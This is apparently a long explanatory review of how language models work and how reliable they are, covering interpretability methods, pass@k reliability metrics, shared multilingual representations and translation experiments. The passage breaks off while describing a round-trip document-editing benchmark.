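# What language models do reliably, and which of their limits remain as they scale

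## How a language model produces text, and four accounts of what it does

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until its estimates fit that writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The results are uneven. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*), while models from several companies still miscounted the coffee mugs in a test picture from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers explain this unevenness in at least four ways. Comparing these accounts takes some knowledge of how a model works, how researchers test claims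 about its inner workings, and how they tell a model that always succeeds from one that usually does.

Suppose someone gives a model the date 2025-03-14 and asks for it in the form "14 March 2025", then asks which weekday it was. To rewrite the date, the model needs little beyond the input except the convention that month three is March. The weekday isn't in the input. A person without a calendar could either remember that it was a Friday or count from a known day. 1 January 2025 was a Wednesday, and 14 March came 72 days later. Dividing 72 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so the weekday is two days after Wednesday, which is Friday.

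Models do perform differently on these two kinds of task. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, gave ten models pairs of dates in different formats and asked whether both meant the same day. Accuracy was between 88% and 97%. When the task was arithmetic, such as finding the date 10,000 days before a given one, accuracy was between 24% and 65%. The format scores are inflated because guessing often succeeds on a yes-or-no question, and the models were small or are now old. Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, tested weekdays specifically. Newer open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with at least four billion parameters named between 34% and 84% of weekdays correctly when they had to answer immediately.

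### From text to the next token

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks, often a word or part of one, that a separate program called the tokeniser cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers build that vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, so where the cuts fall in a date depends on frequency, not on where the day, month and year begin. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of "2025-03-14" cut into "20", "25", "-0", "3", "-1" and "4". Meta's Llama 3 cuts the string 10271606, for 27 October 1606, into "102", "716" and "06", where the middle token joins the last digit of the day to the first two of the year. The tokeniser of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cuts the same string into pairs of digits, and that of Alibaba's Qwen models cuts it into single digits.

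Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model has learned for it. From here on the model keeps one running vector for every token position, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom it holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. A model has a few dozen such layers or more, and each adds something in two steps:

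x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the example, attention brings the fragments of year, month and day together at the position where the answer will begin. The feed-forward units work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector at that position by learned matrices to compute the activity of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and, when active, adds its own vector to the residual stream.

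After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The process from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Software outside the network then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and starts the next forward pass. The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers.

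The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. If the model must answer the weekday question with a single word, any counting has to fit within those layers. It can use more steps if it first writes out that 1 January was a Wednesday and that 72 days followed, because every token it writes becomes input to later passes. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, the practice began in 2022 as a prompting technique that used worked examples or the request to "think step by step", and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 developers have trained models to produce the text without being asked. The text may or may not accurately record the computation that leads to the answer.

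### Scale, tools and interface

The claim that scale will remove a failure can refer to any of three changes. Developers can give a model more parameters or train it on more data with more computation, and users can let the finished model write more text before it answers. These changes differ in who pays for them and how much, and they don't necessarily help with the same failures.

Han and Liu's experiments separate them fairly well. They used the Chinese sexagenary calendar, in which sixty day names follow each other in a fixed rotation. Naming the day is therefore the weekday problem with a cycle of sixty instead of seven, but ordinary text mentions these names far less often. Their wider test had 682 questions in twelve categories, from simple look-ups to date counts. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 series, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters barely changed average accuracy when the models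 answered directly (49% and 50%). A later release that uses only three billion of its parameters for any one token reached 68%. That gain came with the newer generation, but a new release changes data, method and architecture together, so the test does not show which of them mattered.

Qwen3.8-27B named 4% of sexagenary days correctly without written steps, 86% with up to 8,192 tokens of output, and 92% with up to 24,576. The older Qwen3-32B stayed at 2% regardless of how much output it was allowed. Its chains of thought almost never contained a correct date to count from, which it needed to reach the right answer by counting.

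Tools and interface changes leave the model as it is. A tool is outside software that the model can call by writing a command. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week, on the ground that leap years and month boundaries make working it out without one unreliable. With such a function the weekday problem turns back into something like the rewriting problem: the model has to put the date in the form the function accepts and copy out the result. The interface is the form in which a task reaches the model and its answer is read, from tokens to output formats, and it can matter a great deal. In one of Han and Liu's tasks, a program computed how the name of a given day relates to the four names in a person's astrological chart. Qwen3-32B, answering directly, got 1% of the questions right when it received the program's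 complete list of relations, and 92% when it received only the relations in question, set out name by name. Both versions contained the answer. (The short one also had a clearer layout, so the gain does not come from brevity alone.)

Writing more text does not always improve a model's answers, either. When given facts that a program had already computed, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered one type of question correctly 98% of the time directly, but 67% of the time with a chain of thought. In the chain of thought, it recalculated the facts against instructions and got them wrong.

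A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions and passes on its outputs. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. A published score for an agent measures the model and its harness together.

### Testing claims about the inside of a model

The four accounts are claims about what happens between a model's input and its output. Correct answers alone cannot show which accounts are right, because a model that has memorized "Friday" and a model that computes it produce the same word. Researchers therefore examine the vectors inside the model.

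The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from an internal vector. Bhatia and colleagues probed four Qwen2.5 models for whether two differently written dates were the same, and recorded the first layer at which the probe reached 80% accuracy. For dates before 2010, the probe reached that mark halfway up the layers in the smallest model and about a seventh of the way up in the largest, which had seven billion parameters. They conclude that larger models piece broken-up dates back together sooner. Their results for dates from 2010 to 2025 fit that conclusion less well. The smallest model never reached the mark, and the other three all reached it at roughly 60% of their depth.

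A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies the same methods to a particle physics network, points out that a linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information present, because it misses whatever the network encodes nonlinearly.

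With the logit lens, researchers multiply a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, to see which words score highest. If "Friday" already ranks first ten layers before the end, the answer was probably available by then. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Early layers do not, so the lens returns gibberish there. A refinement called the Jacobian lens reduces this problem.

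Neither method intervenes in the model's computation, so neither can establish a cause. Researchers use activation patching to do that. *MURANO* (2026) defines it as taking an internal vector from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. If inserting a vector from a prompt about Monday into a run on a prompt about Thursday makes the model give the answer for Monday, the vector contained information about the day and later layers used it.

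Research on weekdays shows why the difference between probing and patching matters. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, and took this as evidence that models compute with the circle on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for this computation in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes found the circle at the position of the input word. Patching, however, located the sum at layer 18 at the last position of the prompt, where the probes found no circle until layers 22 to 25. When they inserted the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. In the other direction, the vector for "six months after August" made an addition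 prompt produce 14. The transfers did not always work (in the second direction they succeeded in a little over 60% of cases, counting some in which the model printed 114), but the pattern held for weekdays and hours too. This model apparently adds ordinary numbers, rather than using the circle to add, and then converts the sum to a day or month.

Even the circle depends on which directions one examines. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) puts a clock time before the weekday in the prompt and finds that the weekday's vector varies most along a direction that tracks the hour. The day appears in the next two directions.

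Patching has limits of its own. Suppose that replacing the output of some component B raises the logit of the right answer by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether B would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier component A had changed. Patching one place at a time generally cannot tell. Write a and b for the two outputs, a₀ for the usual value of a, and suppose that b normally follows a along the line ma + c. A researcher who patches only A sees states in which b has followed. One who patches only B sees states in which a is still a₀. An interaction of the form

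(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in every one of those states, so a theory that includes it and a theory that leaves it out fit the data equally well, and they part company only when both components change. With five such components in place of two, the share of possible interactions (up to cubic ones) that escape this kind of patching rises from 30% to 71%. How much this matters in practice is less clear. On a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues changed both components and found that the effect moved by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. That is reassuring about one mechanism in one small and old model.

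In ablation, the bluntest of these interventions, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average and see which abilities get worse. If the model then fails at weekday questions but can still rewrite text, it needed the component only for the weekday questions. But another component may take over and hide the loss. Removing a component can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where it fails for reasons unrelated to dates.

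### Measuring reliability

Because models draw tokens at random, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. The basic measure is pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt. For repeated attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service.

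Suppose a model names the weekday correctly with probability 0.97 on each independent attempt. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.03⁴, less than one in a million, so pass@4 is practically 100%. That figure is relevant to someone who can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Someone who runs a calendar on unchecked answers needs every attempt to succeed, and the chance of four successes in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%.

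In practice, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures for each task as follows and then average over tasks, with C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task with nine successes in ten runs, pass^4 is estimated at 126/210, or 60%, and pass@4 at 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a task with no success in n runs may still have a chance of success above zero, and that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), evaluations often report only pass@1 from a single run.

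The calculation with 0.97 assumed that every question is equally hard. If a model always gets the same 97 dates out of 100 right and always fails on the other three, pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 all equal 97%, and asking again doesn't help. Real results lie between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of twenty successes in a row would have been about one in 50,000, yet its pass^20 was 46.89%. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it completes nearly every time. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.60%. It can solve almost every task in the set, but few of them reliably. Failing a task on some attempts needs a different explanation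 from failing it on every attempt.

### Four accounts of what models do

The four accounts are compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition mechanism consists of 28 neurons grouped into clusters, and each cluster handles one narrow numerical pattern. Together the clusters perform a general operation, and later layers convert the result into the name of a day. Supporters of at least three of the accounts could cite this mechanism as an example. The accounts differ on what models typically do, and therefore on which failures to expect and how to fix them.

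According to the conversion account, models mainly read content into a shared internal representation and write it out in another form. An early version appeared in an essay by the head of the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which described language models as "universal translators" that could go from English to Spanish, from a comment to program code, or from an X-ray to a diagnosis. "Universal" referred to the range of inputs and outputs, not to accuracy. If this account is right, a model should easily rewrite the date in any format it has learned to read. Giving the weekday should be hard because the input does not contain it, and a model with nothing to convert may still produce a fluent answer. The remedy is to state the missing information in the prompt or have the model convert the question into a command for a calendar program.

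Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". On this account, models mainly recall and recombine patterns close to their training text, and a chain of thought helps because it brings up related text. Models should then give the right weekday for much-discussed dates and the wrong one for obscure dates, often by a little. Han and Liu observed something like this in a weekday test. The direct answers were too short to contain any written counting, and 62% to 96% of the errors were off by exactly one day, against 33% for random wrong answers. They interpret this as a sign of recall, though a mistake in an internal calculation could also give an answer that is one day off. The same models correctly named the sexagenary day for at most 4% of the same dates. If the retrieval account is right, training text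 that covers more cases should help, as should a search that gives the model the right page. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this account for current systems. He told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

Under the heuristics account, a model relies on many narrow rules rather than the memories described in the retrieval account. Each rule shifts the answer slightly, none is a general procedure, and their combined result is usually right. One rule might favour Friday for certain days in March, and another might shift the answer by a day for each later year. Bhatia and colleagues take a similar view of how models judge whether a date is valid. They found learned associations between patterns of digits, but no explicit calendar "module". Errors should cluster where no rule applies or where rules conflict, as might happen in leap years or in 1900, which was not a leap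 year. Larger models and more varied training would add rules and leave fewer such cases, but some would remain. Guaranteeing correct answers would require a procedure outside the model or a check on its answers.

According to the world-model account, a model builds an internal model of the domain a text describes and computes with it. For dates, this would be a timeline that the model can move along. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used probes to test how neatly models order years, months and days along straight lines in their internal vectors. Models with neater lines answered questions about time more accurately in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but hardly so in Hausa (0.10), where tokenisers break up even the names of months. As the researchers acknowledge, these are correlations from probes,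 so they don't show whether the models use the lines. If the account is right, a model should handle dates that no text has discussed, and its answers should be consistent with each other even when they are wrong. For example, a model that wrongly puts 14 March on a Thursday should put 15 March on a Friday. Failures would occur when input is garbled before it reaches the timeline, which cleaner input would fix, or when the timeline is inaccurate, which training that forces the model to get it right would fix.

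## Shared representations of languages and formats inside the model

The conversion account began with what people use language models for. In his 2023 essay, Jack Cushman, who heads the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, started from embedding spaces, in which a program gives every word a location and places similar concepts near each other. In the classic example, starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Cushman argued that one could also subtract English and add Spanish to turn "king" into "rey", and that encoders for pictures and sound could place images and recordings in the same space. On this view, a model that drafts a legal brief from case summaries is moving from one location to another, much as it does when translating a sentence. Mercedes Rego Perlas, a linguistics professor who helped Cushman translate a later version of a conference talk, pointed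 out that GPT-4, which Cushman had used to translate his slides into Spanish, turned terms with no Spanish counterpart, such as "loss leader", into nonsense, where a human translator would have asked what he meant.

Later researchers turned the intuition into a claim about layers, which *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises as three stages. Early layers map the input to a shared concept space, middle layers process the concepts, and late layers map the result to the output language. If this is right, inputs with the same meaning should produce similar vectors in the middle layers whatever their format, and changing such a vector should change the output in any format. Errors could then arise in the early or late layers even when the middle layers process the concepts correctly.

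### The same meaning in different formats

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested both predictions. They borrowed the term "hub" from a theory in neuroscience, according to which one brain region links what a person knows from sight, hearing and the other senses. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Since a single similarity value is hard to interpret, they compared two of them:

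sim(h(A), h(B)) > sim(h(A), h(C))

Here h is the vector in a given layer, A and B have the same meaning in different formats, and C is an unrelated input in the same format as B. The comparison matters because a model's vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever their content. (*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) controls for this tendency, called anisotropy, and for the length of the code when it revisits the claim that models process program code by way of English.)

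Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The vectors for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The vector for "5+3" resembled the one for "five plus three", as expected when the words match one by one, but it was also closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. In models that accept pictures or audio, the vectors for images resembled those for their captions, and the vectors for recordings resembled those for their labels. In a particularly strict control, a sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to its own logical notation than to the same notation with the two names swapped, so shared words cannot explain the match. BLOOM, the oldest and probably weakest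 of the models, did little better than chance on that test.

They then applied the logit lens. While Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31, almost the end of the network. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers scored the English word "and" above the item that came next. Before the arguments of a function call, they scored argument names, such as "start" and "end", above the values the program needed.

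Wu and colleagues tested the second prediction by changing the vectors. They computed the difference between Llama-3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the tone of the continuation as intended, about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector pointing from "three" to "two", which they had derived from English sentences. The model then wrote 2 instead of 3 and often appended "+1", which kept the equation balanced. At the best setting, this worked in over 90% of 846 sums. Using the words "start" and "end", they got Llama-2 to rewrite up to 67% of 159 calls of the form range(end) as range(0, end).

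Wu and colleagues showed the model Chameleon an image in two colours and replaced the vectors for one colour with a vector for the name of a third. At the best layer, the model correctly named the new colour and the unchanged one more than 80% of the time. The test had only 48 cases and four colours, because Chameleon did not reliably recognise others.

The results with swapped colours and balanced equations are better evidence than the similarities, because they show that later layers use what is in the shared space. They don't show that the model normally goes through English, because a vector made from English words may push the output in the right direction even if the model would not have produced that vector itself.

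### Whether the shared space is English

The language of the middle layers seems to depend on the training data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse of Llama-3's pattern: its middle layers were closer to Chinese words when it processed English. In BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, no language dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM's vectors for a sentence and its translation were still similar, so a model can have a shared space even when the logit lens shows no meaningful words.

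*LinguaMap* (2026) sums up the literature on models such as Llama-2 as evidence of internal "English-thinking". Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked how much of that evidence comes from the probing method. They applied three probes to the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer. The third identifies which language's cluster of vectors a vector belongs to, without using words.

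The plain logit lens consistently gave far more weight to English than the other two probes, which favoured the languages of the task. In Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way up the network, the logit lens still found a lot of English where the cluster probe already indicated the task's languages. Both results can be accurate, because a vector can lie among Turkish vectors and still be closest to an English word in the output vocabulary. The tuned lens is also biased. Its correction is fitted to predict the last layer, so it may attribute the final language to earlier layers. The models also differed in ways that the choice of probe does not explain. In a test using known translations, English competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

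Patching, or copying a vector from one run of a model into another, doesn't require identifying the vector's language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for sentences that Google's Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in the vector from a good run on a different sentence.

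When the good run would have answered in English and the bad run in another language, copying a vector from the first into the second had almost no effect in the early layers. By layer 16 of 34, copying switched most outputs to English, regardless of which sentence the vector came from. The content of the sentence began to matter only at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying a vector from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a vector from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice among languages other than English came later, around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models, with eight and nine billion parameters.

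So the three-stage picture needs a correction, at least for these models. A default to English appears first, then the content, then the actual output language. But the experiment covers only the last position of the prompt. The model may have worked out the content several layers earlier, at the positions of the words themselves, with attention bringing it to the last position at layer 17.

If language and content are separate signals, it should be possible to subtract one from the other, as Cushman suggested. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports this for NLLB-200, a Meta model built only for translation. It tested words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. At first, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept, because each language sat in its own region. In a subset of 39 languages, subtracting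 each language's average position raised the ratio to as much as 4.01. Training on translated sentences would clearly favor this arrangement in NLLB-200, but general language models had no such training objective.

### Predicting translation from each language separately

A dedicated translation system learns from millions of matched sentence pairs, whereas a general language model learns to predict the next token in mostly English text that rarely puts a sentence directly beside its translation. The general model's ability to translate well is therefore a puzzle. In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov (2025) suggests that models learn both from "local" cases, in which a sentence and its translation occur close together, and from "global" cases, in which separate documents in different languages cover the same subject. The global cases would be of little use without some shared representation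 of what the documents say.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, derived a test from this. If a model reads a sentence into a shared space and writes the translation out of it, it needs to know the two languages but needs no special machinery for the pair. Its score on translation from S to T should then follow from its skill in S and its skill in T. They fitted two formulas:

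linear: t(S,T) = β_S·l_S + β_T·l_T + β_0
bilinear: t(S,T) = β_S·l_S + β_T·l_T + β_ST·(l_S·l_T) + β_0

Here l is the model's score on a test within one language, and the β values are fitted constants. The translation score t is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences, usually up to four words long, a translation shares with a reference translation. The bilinear formula adds an interaction term between the two languages. When l was measured in 18 languages with GlobalMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, the linear formula explained 0.739 of the variance (R²) in Llama-3.1-8B's translation scores and the bilinear formula explained 0.741. Both formulas explained 0.510 for Aya-23-8B.

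However, the extra term is a weak test for machinery specific to a language pair. It is the product of two skill scores, so it is large whenever the model is good at both languages, whether or not they are related. It could therefore miss machinery that serves only Spanish and Portuguese. A second analysis by Brinton and colleagues handles this better. They used the translation scores to estimate one effect for each language as a source and another as a target, then predicted each pair's score by adding the two relevant effects. These sums explained 93.2% of the variance for Llama and 87.9% for Aya, which leaves at most about 7% and 12% for pair-specific effects and noise combined.

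Even a perfect fit would not reveal the mechanism, because a model with separate machinery for every language pair would show the same pattern if each piece worked as well as the amount of text in the two languages allowed. Llama's average BLEU score varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages, which could mean that writing a language is harder for models than reading it. But as Brinton and colleagues acknowledge, BLEU gives no credit for a correct synonym or a word with a different ending, so translations into some languages may score lower even when they are just as good. The fit also depends on which skill is measured. Accuracy on a grammar test explained only 0.294 of the variance for Llama, partly because the model had nearly perfect grammar scores in many languages.

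For causal evidence, Brinton and colleagues looked for attention heads that help a model produce the right translation. They compared the probability of a correct translation after the matching source sentence with its probability after a different one, and estimated how much each head contributed to the difference. Many of the same heads contributed most across 56 translation directions among eight languages, and some did so in all 56. The researchers then disabled the ten most helpful heads by replacing their outputs with averages. BLEU fell for every target language, by roughly twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads in the same layers. The models also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on GlobalMMLU, which involves no translation. Grammar was affected less. These heads evidently serve many languages and more than one task, but they are far from the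 whole mechanism, since disabling random heads in the same layers lowered BLEU by about half as much.

The most practical test concerned Xhosa, a South African language with little text online. Brinton and colleagues trained one copy of a model on matched Xhosa and English sentences. Another copy got ordinary Xhosa text with some English, French and German mixed in, and no translations. The BLEU scores for translation into English were:

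| Model | Before | Ordinary text | Matched sentences | Share of the gain from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |

Training on matched sentences also harmed Llama's French-to-English translation more than training on ordinary text did. The score fell from 43.27 to 38.87 with matched sentences and to 42.28 with ordinary text. The conversion account predicts this result, because once a model has a shared space, learning to read Xhosa should be enough to translate from it. Translation into English does not test the separate ability to write Xhosa.

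### How the shared space forms during training

Brinton and colleagues studied finished models and left open whether those models needed translated text to develop a shared space. Körner and colleagues tracked how such a space develops across 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, saved during training.

In the researchers' example, the model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. They average its vectors from these runs and insert the average while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model now writes "moulin", French for "mill", the vector carried the concept without fixing the language. The full experiment used 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages.

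This worked from early in training. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally. Körner and colleagues also tried vectors from a task in which the model copied English words. For Chinese and Russian output, these were no better than the vectors averaged over other languages, and sometimes worse, which is evidence against the idea that concepts first form in English and then spread to other languages. Inserted concepts helped most with English output, less with Chinese and least with Russian.

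Native speakers who examined the answers found that inserting the vector had changed which meaning the model chose, so part of the improvement was not better translation. The French word "avocat", for example, can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally wrote "avocado", but with the inserted vector it wrote "attorney", the answer on the list. Averaging over several languages had removed the ambiguity, because most of the others have separate words for the two meanings. The automatic scoring also counted "woman" as a wrong translation of "femme", because the answer on the list was "wife". An exact-match score can therefore rise or fall without any change in how well the model translates.

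In the last tenth of its training, EuroLLM received sentences matched across many languages, whereas earlier matched text had mostly involved English. Translation improved, especially for languages with less training data, such as Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new matched sentences caused the improvement. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, so either change, or both, could be responsible.

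### Correct answers that never reach the output

If the late layers write out what the middle layers have worked out, a model may find the right answer and still fail to express it. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how often this happens. They gave Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B 400 words to translate, from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They read the middle layers with the logit lens and accepted the right word there in any language except the source. The share of failures that they attribute to the last step is

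(correct in a middle layer − correct in the output) / wrong in the output

Suppose a model had the right word somewhere in its middle layers for 76 of 100 inputs but gave the correct translation for only 40. The last step would account for 36 of the 60 failures, or 60%. By this measure, the last step caused more than half of failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. It caused 91% of failures when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. Over 90% of the correct translations had appeared earlier in some other language, which is also consistent with this explanation.

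Aya failed in the opposite way on Telugu input. The right word seldom appeared at any layer (25% of the time on average), so the late layers could rarely lose it.

Bafna and colleagues' criterion is generous, because it counts a task as solved if the correct word appears even once, in any middle layer and in any of about three dozen languages. Success in the middle layers also depended partly on the output language. With Spanish input, Aya's success rate there was 33 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages. Even these figures may overstate the role of English, given what Bayazit and colleagues found about the logit lens.

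Most experiments on the shared space have used models with one to nine billion parameters, because researchers need access to the internal vectors and must run the model many times. These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how often today's largest models find an answer and then fail to write it correctly. Bafna and colleagues repeated their test with Llama-3.1-70B on only four language pairs. The larger model found the right answer in its middle layers for about as many words as the small one, but wrote more of those answers correctly. Failures at this last step still made up a large share of its remaining errors.

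### Questions that go wrong on the way into English

Models that reason in written steps often follow a similar route in their output. Given a maths problem in Swahili, they restate it in English, solve it in English and answer in Swahili. Because these stages are written out, researchers can correct one and see what happens to the rest. The written English is not direct evidence of the language used in the middle layers.

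Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested how much of Qwen3-4B's difficulty with maths problems in Swahili came from understanding the problem and how much from writing the answer. On the easiest level of a maths test, the model solved 96.5% of the problems in English and 29.3% of the same problems in Swahili. Starting its chain of thought with a correct English translation of the problem raised accuracy in Swahili to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the chain of thought instead of the final reply raised accuracy only to 31.7% without the translation, and to 90.1% with it.

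Because the two changes might overlap, Kang and colleagues credit each with its average gain, with and without the other. For the translation this is

½ [(S_U − S_0) + (S_UT − S_T)]

where S_0 is accuracy without changes, S_U with the translation, S_T with the answer taken from the chain of thought, and S_UT with both. For Swahili the result is 58.6 points of the 67.2-point gap to English, or 87%. Writing accounts for 3%. They assign the remaining 10% to reasoning, which they did not test directly. At the hardest level, the translation lifted Swahili from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% for English.

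This can be reconciled with the finding by Bafna and colleagues that most answers were lost in writing. The answer to a maths problem is usually a number, which takes almost no Swahili to write, whereas translating a word consists almost entirely of writing in the other language. Where a conversion fails therefore depends on whether understanding or writing is the difficult part. The gain from translation also does not decide between the conversion and retrieval accounts, because an English version of a problem is both easier to understand and closer to most of the model's training text.

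A model could avoid the loss by reasoning in the language of the question. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared this with reasoning in English and found that English usually gave more correct answers, with a larger advantage for harder questions and for languages with less training data. But when the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ reasoned in English about maths problems in languages with little training data, 77% of its wrong answers came from mistranslations that it would have avoided in the original language, compared with 30% for languages with plenty of data. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified these errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between them.

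Reasoning in English helps when the translation is right, so Kang and colleagues tried to fix only the wrong translations. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to detect when it had misunderstood a question, and had GPT-4.1 translate those questions. Translating about a fifth of the questions raised average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% for translating all of them. The classifier flagged 86% of the Swahili questions but only 4% of the German ones. On a set of science questions, where the classifier was worse at detecting misunderstandings, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, about two fifths of the gain from translating everything.

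## How reliably models convert content from one format to another

If language models are best at conversion, they should fail at it less often than at other tasks. But conversions are hard to grade because a sentence or a report has many acceptable versions. When models turn written proofs into checkable code, a proof checker rejects faulty results, but most documents have no such checker. Researchers have instead tested models by having them undo their own edits, and by designing conversions with only one correct result.

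### Editing a document and undoing the edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on documents from 52 lines of work, including bookkeeping, crystallography, genealogy and sheet music. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real plain-text files of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each file has five to ten pairs of instructions, and the second instruction in each pair reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Other edits convert the ledger's amounts to euros or rewrite it in the syntax of a different accounting program. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of sections, the instructions include saving that information in an extra file.

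Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so the model cannot look back at the original. With M for the model and s for the document, a round trip works like this:

t = M(s, forward instruction)
ŝ = M(t, backward instruction)
score = sim(s, ŝ)

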